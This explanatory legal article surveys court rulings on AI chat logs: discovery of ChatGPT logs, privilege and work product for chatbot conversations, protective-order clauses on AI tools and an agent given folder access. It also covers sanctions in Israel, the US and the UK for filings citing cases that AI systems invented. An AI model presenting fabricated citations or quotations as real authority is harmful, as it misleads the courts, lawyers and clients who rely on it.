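OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that, as all parties agreed, the sample contained private, confidential "and even privileged information" of people with no stake in the case. It cited an article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation. The concern is real for anyone who has described a legal problem to a chatbot. Even with his name removed, the facts in Heppner's prompts would have identified him to a reader who knew about GWG's collapse. Users also cannot claim privilege over conversations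 they do not know are in the sample.

On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders. The law firm Jones Walker explains that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' works could still show whether ChatGPT's output competes with or replaces those works. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the logs had been reduced from tens of billions to 20 million, they would be de-identified, and a protective order covered them. OpenAI had relied on a securities case about wiretapped telephone calls. Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, whereas people on a tapped line do not choose to speak to the police.

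Rakoff cited this order six weeks later to support his finding that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, but it supports that finding less than he suggested. Stein was reviewing Magistrate Judge Wang's decision, which he could overturn only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as holding that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. Wang would not have needed to balance them if users had no privacy interest worth protecting. The safeguards were also central to Stein's decision, and Heppner had none of them, since prosecutors wanted to read his conversations under his own name.

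On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### What an ordinary conversation can prove

Many of the AI conversations that matter in court were not meant as preparation for a court case. In a Delaware case about a video game studio, a chief executive's exchanges with ChatGPT helped show how a company had planned to get out of a contract.

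Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough revenue. The contract left operational control with the studio's two founders and its manager, Ted Gill, and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. In spring 2025, Krafton's finance team projected that releasing the game *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger a further payment of about $191.8 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had already overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover".

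According to Vice Chancellor Will (2026) in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, a colleague warned Kim over the workplace messaging service Slack on 2 June that dismissing the three men for cause would probably not cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim consulted ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". At its suggestion he set up an internal task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the payment or take over the studio. He then asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal.

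ChatGPT produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Krafton's head of strategy. The document advised Krafton to tell fans repeatedly that quality and their trust came first, and to lock down the rights to publish the game on Steam, the main online store for PC games. It also recommended preparing legal memoranda, keeping key staff, and combining legal and financial pressure with incentives. Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites without the studio's involvement, locked the studio out of Steam, and sent the founders a letter from its legal department. On 1 July it dismissed Gill and both founders, giving a premature release as the only reason.

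Krafton replaced that reason with others during the lawsuit, and Will found these to be pretexts. She reinstated Gill with full control of the studio and extended the period for earning the further payment by the length of his absence. She left any damages for a second phase of the case.

The conversations alone did not decide the case. Will considered them alongside the Slack messages and the financial projections, and most of her reasoning on pretext concerns what Krafton already knew about the founders' reduced roles. ChatGPT's strategy was damaging because Krafton carried it out. If Kim had asked for the advice and ignored it, it would have revealed little about his intentions, because the words were not his.

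Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the exchange about cancelling the payment. Because he had complained to a colleague on Slack about ChatGPT's answer, Will could still quote it. Deleting the logs gave the other side an awkward admission to use against him.

Commentators take the case as a warning about privilege. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* notes that an executive's use of AI may not be privileged if it involves no legal advice from counsel, and Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Drawing the Line Between AI and the Law* (2026) says the court treated chat history like internet search history. Work-product protection would not have helped Krafton much either. Kim knew by early June that a lawsuit was possible, and the advice to prepare a legal defence resembles trial preparation. But the strategy as a whole was a business plan for avoiding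 a payment, and Krafton would have wanted such a plan even without the threat of a lawsuit.

### Tool names, upload lists and experts' prompts

Even where work product protects what a litigant typed, an opponent can learn something about how the litigant used AI. In *Morgan*, V2X obtained the name of the tool because the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado found that Morgan had asserted, without support, that naming it would reveal his strategy. V2X had a legitimate reason to ask, since Morgan appeared to have already given its confidential documents to an AI system. Magistrate Judge Braswell gave Morgan ten days to name any platform he had used with that material. V2X then had ten more days to tell her whether it wanted further relief.

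A tool's name will rarely reveal much, though it might if the tool did only one job, such as estimating damages in discrimination cases. Braswell left open the possibility that a litigant could prove that a tool's name was revealing.

The order in *Tate* was more intrusive. Judge Dorfman protected most of Tate's conversations but required the company to list all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT, by Bates number (the number stamped on each page a party produces) where possible. *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) says this requirement "takes much of the shine off the win". The list can give an opponent grounds to allege a breach of the protective order, and it partly reveals what the other side was studying. Dorfman pointed to possible breaches and urged the parties to agree on a rule about AI.

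Such a list can reveal work product. In *Sporck v. Peil*, a 1985 appeals case that Braswell cited but did not need to apply, the court protected a lawyer's choice of documents, out of thousands produced, because it showed what the lawyer thought important. If Tate gave ChatGPT everything he had received, a list would reveal nothing about his thinking, but if he picked 12 pages from 10,000, the defendants would learn which 12 worried or encouraged him. Braswell's order avoided most of this difficulty because it required only the names of tools used with confidential material. A judge who needs more could limit the list to documents marked confidential, or read it privately before deciding whether the other side should see it.

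Expert witnesses have much less protection. Baker Donelson reports that in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered production of the AI prompts and queries an expert had used in her analysis. It reasoned that how she narrowed down the defendants' documents was "an aspect of methodology", which opponents may examine. The ruling that Minerva26 reported on 2 December 2026 also concerned prompts used to choose the documents an expert would review. It may well be a later stage of the same case, so the two should not be counted as independent authorities without comparing the docket numbers.

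The result makes sense either way. An expert who reads 400 documents out of 90,000 can give an honest opinion of those 400 and still be wrong if the search missed the important ones. The other side can test for that only if it knows what the expert searched for. This argument is weaker for prompts that only help with writing. The federal rules protect drafts of an expert's report, so an expert who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph has a reasonable claim to keep that exchange private.

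A party who testifies also loses some freedom to use AI, at least during the testimony. The plaintiff in *Jones v. Delta Air Lines* kept ChatGPT open at her deposition, and her claim of attorney-client privilege failed. Baker Donelson adds that the court later dismissed her case on other grounds. Work product would have been a better argument, since she was representing herself in a pending lawsuit, but it should not have allowed her to use ChatGPT while testifying. A deposition is meant to record what the witness knows, and even a lawyer sitting beside her could not have whispered answers. If a witness reads a chatbot's notes to refresh her memory, the federal evidence rules may also entitle the other side to see them.

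### AI clauses in protective orders

A litigant who gives an opponent's documents to a chatbot may also breach a protective order, and protection for the litigant's own thinking does not excuse that. Documents from the other side usually come under such an order, which limits what anyone may do with them. Most of these orders forbid disclosure in general terms. Braswell thought the order in *Morgan* might already have covered sending confidential documents to a provider that stores them, but both sides wanted a clearer rule.

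They proposed different ones. Morgan's would have allowed any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms did not let the provider train on the data or have staff review it. Braswell found this too vague and thought it dealt mainly with break-ins by outsiders. V2X's was stricter, but seemed to her tailored to the company's own contracts with AI providers. She wrote her own clause, under which nobody may put confidential material into an AI platform unless the provider's contract:

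- forbids it to store or use the inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids it to disclose them to third parties, except where this is essential to the service and those parties accept equivalent duties;
- lets the user have the material deleted on request.

Anyone relying on such a contract must keep written proof of its terms. Braswell told Morgan that he could no longer put V2X's confidential documents into standard ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

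Five days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (2026). People living near a chemical plant in Kansas City sued its past and present owners over toxic emissions. The protective order already restricted the use of AI tools with confidential documents. The owners asked Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell to extend the restriction to everything produced in discovery, and she agreed. Parties may now share these documents, including non-confidential ones, only with "closed" AI tools, which keep the data secure and do not use it to train models for others.

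Mitchell's main reason was that nobody can take a document back from an open tool that has trained on it. This matters when a party hands over a privileged document by mistake and asks for it back. The owners also work in an industry the government classes as critical infrastructure, and two of them are subject to European data protection law. Mitchell added that if opponents could upload anything, parties would be tempted to produce less or black out more.

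The residents replied, with good reason, that nothing in the order stops them from posting the same non-confidential documents on a public website, and the owners conceded this. Mitchell answered that AI tools could become a central repository, open to the public at a scale not possible before. This is unconvincing because AI companies also gather training data from public websites, so a document posted there could end up in a model anyway. Her point about mistaken disclosure is stronger, but it also depends on the documents being used for training. It has little force against a consumer account with training turned off, although the provider would still hold a copy for a time.

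Other courts have begun to write such rules. At least five federal district courts had issued or analysed AI clauses by May 2026, according to *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026). Some judges address AI in advance. In a group of 28 related cases against the gaming company Roblox and others, a California magistrate judge refused to add the defendants' AI wording to the court's model protective order because his standing order already had provisions on AI tools, according to *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (eDiscovery Today, 2026).

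### An AI agent with access to a folder

*Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided in Kansas on 2 December 2026, concerned what it means to give a document to an AI tool. Airbnb is suing Alan Tillman, who represents himself, over trademarks. The protective order required anyone who "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool to certify in writing first that the tool was secure, that unauthorised people could not get access, and that the party could delete the material.

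Airbnb gave Tillman settlement agreements, marketing data and an expert's report, among other things. He kept them on his own computer, in a folder he had opened to Codex, an OpenAI agent that can work through a user's files. He certified nothing, and at his deposition in July he told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded", though he acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report.

Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them. Robinson reports that Tillman asked her to rewrite the clause to cover an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a file. She declined and noted that he would have violated his version too. She permanently barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files where his AI tools could not access them, and made him pay Airbnb's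 reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case or to strike the filings it had helped him write. Either side can still file objections with the district judge.

Wieland was right about the expert's report. When an agent of this kind reads a file, it usually sends the text to a model on the provider's servers, even though the file stays on the user's disk. For Airbnb, this is little different from an upload.

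Files that the agent could have opened but didn't are a harder case. If a litigant gives an agent access to a folder of 500 documents and it reads three, the provider receives the text of only those three, but on Wieland's approach the litigant has submitted all 500. One practical reason for this result is that the clause calls for safeguards before submission, and the litigant cannot know in advance which files the agent will choose. Under this approach, a lawyer who lets an agent search a whole drive may breach an order in a case the agent was never asked about.

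Part of the certificate was also hard to give honestly. Tillman told Airbnb that he could erase his own folder but could not vouch for OpenAI's retention and backup systems. He had at least a Business-level account, but few paying customers of any AI company could inspect those systems. Braswell's clause is more workable on this point because it requires a contractual right to deletion, which a litigant can prove by producing the contract.

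### Who can afford a compliant tool

Braswell acknowledged that her clause would bar most free and cheap AI services from handling confidential documents, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Accounts that meet her conditions may be available only to organisations, or may cost more than someone without a lawyer is likely to pay. In a footnote, she asked how litigants who cannot afford better AI would keep up with large firms, but she did not answer the question. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* raises the same concern and notes that more AI use by people without lawyers also puts new burdens on courts and opponents.

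Mitchell gave the cost less weight. The residents in *Jeffries* complained that closed tools would make their case more expensive, but they had not estimated by how much. She replied that class actions are expensive anyway and that the restriction applied to both sides. The lack of an estimate is a fair criticism, since lawyers running a class action could have produced one. The argument that both sides face the same restriction is much less persuasive outside such a case, because a sum that is a minor expense for a defence contractor may stop a dismissed employee from using AI on the documents at all.

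The restriction still has a sound basis because V2X's confidential files could include other employees' medical and personnel records. Those employees did not agree to let Morgan put their records into ChatGPT, and his lack of money does not reduce the risk to them.

A litigant could lower the cost by running a free model on a home computer, which would not send the documents to anyone. This would take a fairly powerful machine and some skill. Read literally, Braswell's clause still requires a contract with an "AI provider", so it would be wise to get the judge's permission first. A judge could also make the richer party pay for the other party's compliant account, provided the richer party could not see what the other typed into it.

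The easiest remedy is to mark fewer documents confidential. Braswell strongly cautioned both sides against marking too many, and her clause lets Morgan use any AI tool on documents that aren't marked. This would not help in *Jeffries*, where the restriction covers every document produced.

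## Israel's Supreme Court and filings that cite invented cases

Lawyers can also get into trouble over what AI adds to their court papers. Tsur's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'*, a September 2026 report for the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS, discussed Rakoff's ruling alongside an Israeli Supreme Court decision that rebuked a lawyer for citing court decisions invented by an AI system. Such invented citations are often called hallucinations.

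Tsur summarizes both cases briefly and does not date the New York ruling, which came in February 2026, a year after the Israeli ruling of February 2025. Tsur writes that Heppner opened "31 separate chats", but Rakoff's figure refers to documents. Tsur also writes that the platforms' terms make clear that conversations are not confidential, but the policy Rakoff cited does not go that far.

### A divorce petition with 36 citations

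In the Israeli case, a Muslim couple consulted one lawyer together and signed a short divorce agreement, which a Sharia court approved. The woman later asked to cancel a clause in which she gave up her rights under civil law. According to CTech's *Lawyer's AI reliance results in fictitious court citations in Supreme Court petition*, she said someone had inserted the clause without her knowledge after the couple agreed on their terms. She lost in the Sharia courts and petitioned the Supreme Court.

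Israel's Supreme Court is the country's highest court of appeal and also sits as the High Court of Justice, where people can challenge public bodies directly. In that role it supervises the religious courts, though it intervenes in their rulings only on narrow grounds.

The woman's lawyer, appointed through legal aid, cited 36 judgments, supposedly from the Supreme Court. Justice Gila Canfy-Steinitz described the results of a check in passages quoted by The Jewish Press (2025). Five of the cited rulings did not exist in any legal database. In 14 references, the case number, type of proceeding, parties or content did not match. At least 24 included quotations or claims unrelated to the ruling cited. These figures add up to more than 36, so some references must have had more than one of these faults.

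The lawyer first called this a "writing error", then said she had relied on a website, which she did not name, that colleagues had recommended. Canfy-Steinitz inferred from the pattern of errors that the site very probably used AI. Tsur reports this inference as fact.

Canfy-Steinitz wrote that a lawyer who files such a document breaches duties to the client, the court, the opposing party and the legal profession. Using AI does not reduce those duties, so lawyers must check a document thoroughly before filing it.

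She considered the petition on its merits so that the woman would not suffer for her lawyer's conduct, but dismissed it because she found no grounds for interfering with the Sharia courts' rulings. She imposed no financial penalty because this was the first such case to reach the Supreme Court, though she acknowledged that lower courts had already seen others. In future cases, she wrote, using the courts' powers against such filings would be "not a right, but an obligation".

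### From a warning to 30,000 shekels

Five days later the Supreme Court dismissed another petition with invented citations. An animal welfare association had challenged a temporary law that made it easier to shoot stray dogs near the Gaza border. Neither the government's lawyers nor Justice Noam Sohlberg could find any of the cases the association had cited. When Sohlberg told the association to produce them, it asked instead to withdraw the petition, and to pay no costs because it had little money.

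Sohlberg refused both requests in the Israeli Supreme Court case *Association for the Advancement of Dogs' Rights v. Minister of Agriculture* (2025). People who ask the High Court of Justice for relief must come with "clean hands", meaning they must have dealt honestly with the court. Judges had mostly applied this rule to people who hid facts. Sohlberg explained that lies about the law had seemed unlikely, because anyone could look up the case and discover them. He saw no reason to treat a false precedent more leniently than a false fact, whatever software had produced it.

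The association had to pay the ministry 7,000 shekels, then about $2,000. Sohlberg did not make its lawyers pay personally or refer them to the bar, partly because they had filed the petition before Canfy-Steinitz's ruling. He added that from then on the courts would treat everyone as warned. Ravia and Hammer (2025), in *Israeli Supreme Court Warns of AI Hallucinations in Pleadings*, present the case as a sign that litigants had ignored Canfy-Steinitz's warning, but these lawyers could not have read it before filing.

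Sohlberg carried out that threat on 22 March 2026, in *Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality*. The city had refused to provide a special-education pupil, who split his time between his separated parents, with school transport from his father's home. In its refusal letter, the city quoted numbered sections of an education ministry circular, but the ministry told the father's lawyer that it knew of no such circular. The city also cited court rulings for statements that Sohlberg could not find in them.

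The city eventually agreed to provide the transport, leaving only a dispute over legal costs. In opposing costs, the city cited another case that did not exist. When Sohlberg asked specifically about its use of AI, the city cited a real judgment for something it did not contain.

Sohlberg ordered the city to pay 30,000 shekels, roughly $10,000, and wrote that the time for patience had passed. The city's lawyer had blamed help from trainees. Sohlberg replied that the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it and cannot pass that responsibility on to a trainee or a machine.

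He thought the city's letter to the father was worse than its court filings. In court, the other side's lawyer or the judge will probably notice a false authority. Someone who receives an official refusal full of legal references will usually accept it, and people with the least money and knowledge are the least likely to challenge it. Canfy-Steinitz agreed, but warned that having an official check the output may not be enough, because people tend to trust automated systems too much.

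The Supreme Court's financial penalties have risen from nothing to 7,000 and then 30,000 shekels. Sohlberg attributed most of the last penalty to the city's treatment of the father, and the city had repeated the conduct after the father pointed it out, so the 30,000 shekels can't be read as the penalty for an invented citation alone. No lawyer paid personally in any of the three cases, though Sohlberg considered ordering the city's lawyer to do so and decided against it "this time".

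Lower courts have been less consistent about who pays. In the Tel Aviv District Court, Judge Ilan Daphni dismissed a proposed $1 billion class action against Israel's health funds and ordered the lawyer to pay $1,320 to one of the funds and the same to the state, according to Ynetnews' *Judge dismisses class action lawsuit after attorney cites fake AI-generated precedents*. In another proposed class action, against the insurer AIG, a judge found that five cited rulings did not exist. The businessman who had brought the case, seeking about 110 million shekels, withdrew it and had to pay 20,000 shekels himself, according to Ynetnews' *AI hallucinations help sink multimillion-dollar class action against AIG*. The client bears the loss of the case, which can be far larger than the costs order.

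In May 2024 the Israel Bar Association told lawyers to verify AI output and, in some situations, to tell the court that material came exclusively from an AI system (Kolof, *Artificial intelligence within the justice system*). On 17 September 2026 its national ethics committee published a stricter opinion that also covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Dobrovitsky (2026), in *You must not let AI agents run your case*, reports that lawyers may not let an agent make important decisions about a case, give independent legal advice or file court papers without adequate human supervision and approval. They may use one for limited, reversible technical steps that a person has decided on beforehand.

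### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out a version of the duty Sohlberg described. Anyone who signs or files a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Good faith is no defence if the inquiry was inadequate. The rule also binds people who represent themselves.

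In a Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides broke the rule. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six cases cited in the briefs, four cited by the city's lawyers and two by Withers's lawyers. Three of the city's four were in a motion disputing the other side's legal bill.

Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer who also signed them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), Aycock sanctioned all four on 8 June:

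| Lawyer | What the lawyer did | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson, for Withers | Drafted a brief with an AI program and did not check the cases | $2,500 fine, two-year bar from the court, course on AI |
| Kathryn Williams, for the city | Researched with an AI tool and ignored her own firm's rule on checking | $3,500 fine, two-year bar from the court |
| Shauncey Ridgeway, for Withers | Signed without checking the citations | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
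| Mark McClinton, for the city | Let Williams add his signature to papers he had not read | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

Aycock also revoked Wilson's and Williams's permission to appear in the case and sent her order to the bars of the three states concerned. The clients lost their lawyers and their March trial date.

Ridgeway and McClinton had not used AI and did not know that their colleagues had. Aycock found them careless rather than dishonest, but their signatures still made them responsible. Wilson said she had not known that AI could invent cases, or even what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologising to Aycock, Wilson filed two more papers with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

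Williams argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for that, quoting another judge's phrase, "stroke of pure luck". The English High Court had rejected the same excuse a year earlier in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The judges were right, because the purpose of a citation is to let the opponent and the judge check the statement, and a false one wastes their time even if the statement is true.

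The $8,000 in fines was less than Ramat Gan had to pay, but the sanctions were much harsher on the lawyers. An Israeli lawyer who reads only the Supreme Court's three decisions might still expect a client to bear the cost. American courts have gone further in other cases too. Steptoe reports that the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* five days before Aycock's order.

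### How a model produces a case that does not exist

A language model generates text piece by piece, based on what is likely to follow the text so far. Legal citations are easy to imitate this way because they have a fixed form, with party names, a volume and page number, a court and a year. A model trained on many real citations can fill in each part plausibly without looking anything up, so the result may not match a real decision.

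One of the invented cases in *Withers* was *City of Grenada v. Harrelson*, 84 So. 3d 35, supposedly decided by the Mississippi Court of Appeals in 2012. The court, the Mississippi city of Grenada, and the "So. 3d" series that prints the state's decisions are all real, so a reader who knows Mississippi law would notice nothing odd until they tried to find the case.

Three immigration judges in Britain saw a model fill in such details in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). ("UK" stands for an appellant whose name the tribunal withheld.) An adviser had cited a case called *Horleston*, which did not exist. When the judges asked Google's AI search about it, the search named the appeal judges who had supposedly heard the case. When they reworded the question, it named different ones. Everyone it named was sitting on that court at the time.

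Software that searches a database of real cases before it answers makes fewer such errors, but still makes some. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others, which put the rate for specialist legal research tools at 17% to 33%. Newer products may do better. A lawyer still has to read the decision, because a real case can be cited for something it does not contain. Most of the bad references in the Israeli divorce petition were of this kind.

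Tsur's last example is Lynn White, a 71-year-old Californian facing eviction who had no money for a lawyer and won her appeal with help from ChatGPT. She used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to check that each case existed. This is much better than no check, but the Upper Tribunal now requires more of legal representatives who apply for judicial review there. They must also confirm that each citation leads to the case and that the case supports the point for which they cite it.

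The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported totals of 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December. Charlotin therefore added about five cases a day between December and October, up from fewer than three a day over the previous six months.

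Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list behind these figures mainly covers decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. False citations that nobody notices are therefore not counted. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opponents checking more often.

### Accuracy and secrecy

The duty of a lawyer or litigant to verify what they tell the court is separate from privilege, which determines what a client may keep from an opponent. A lawyer who drafts on a secure enterprise account protects the client's secrets but still breaks this duty if the filing cites an invented case. A client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a consumer chatbot may lose privilege in the letter, even if the chatbot's answer is entirely correct.

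Heppner gave his reports to his lawyers at Quinn Emanuel and did not file them, so he would have broken no duty to the court even if Claude had invented every case in them. The lawyers would have had to check those cases before using them in a brief.

Privilege becomes relevant to invented citations when a judge wants to know how one got into a filing. The lawyer may have to describe the prompts used, and a Californian judge in *Tremblay* treated such prompts as opinion work product. The lawyer could try to withhold them, but Judge Aycock took candour into account when she set the sanctions, so refusing to explain could lead to heavier sanctions.

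The Upper Tribunal addressed both subjects in one decision. The adviser who had cited *Horleston* told the judges that he also used ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and summarise government decision letters. The judges said that putting confidential documents into "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain", and so breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They accepted "closed" tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

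Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes this as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on privilege and AI tools. The judges finished the decision in November 2025, but it was published on 19 February 2026, according to the Law Gazette (2026). Rakoff's written opinion came out two days earlier, so neither ruling could have relied on the other.

The tribunal went further than Rakoff and explained less. He treated typing into Claude as telling a third party, whereas the tribunal treated using ChatGPT as publishing to the world. That is normally inaccurate, because the provider stores the text but does not post it for anyone to read. ChatGPT is also not open-source software, which is software whose code the public can inspect and reuse. The judges seem to have meant services on consumer terms. If using ChatGPT were publication, an opponent could read the conversation,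 and even work product would lose its protection.

The remark also carries limited weight because the tribunal was deciding whether to report two legal representatives to their regulators, and no opponent was demanding the documents. Privilege belongs to the client, and the judges did not explain how an adviser could waive it by uploading a letter without the client's permission. The passage is a sensible warning to lawyers about confidentiality, but a later court should hesitate to adopt its rule on waiver.

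### A client's chats under Israeli law

In her 2025 ruling, Canfy-Steinitz mentioned the leakage of information into AI systems as one of their risks, but she had no reason to decide how this would affect a client's privilege. The bar's September 2026 opinion restricts how lawyers handle confidential information with AI, but it does not govern clients who use a chatbot on their own.

Gil (2026), in the Globes article *Consulted AI before you went to a lawyer?*, contrasted Rakoff's ruling with the Texas decision in *Tate* and suggested that the dispute could soon reach Israel. Experts in the article warned that questions put to a chatbot are exposed. Gil wrote that the Texas judge had recognised a privilege, but the judge protected work product, a distinction that would also matter in Israel.

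Israel's Evidence Ordinance protects anything exchanged between a lawyer and a client, or someone acting for the client, if it relates to the lawyer's professional services. Heppner's exchanges with Claude would probably not qualify, because no lawyer took part in them. The reports he sent to his lawyers would be more likely to qualify, at least as messages to counsel. An Israeli court might then face the same argument Rakoff did about the copies Heppner kept at home.

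Israeli case law recognises a separate privilege for documents whose main purpose is to prepare for litigation. This privilege looks more likely to protect conversations with a chatbot, because it depends on why someone made the document and does not obviously require a lawyer to have ordered it. As with American work product, a client would have a better claim for conversations held after someone threatened to sue.
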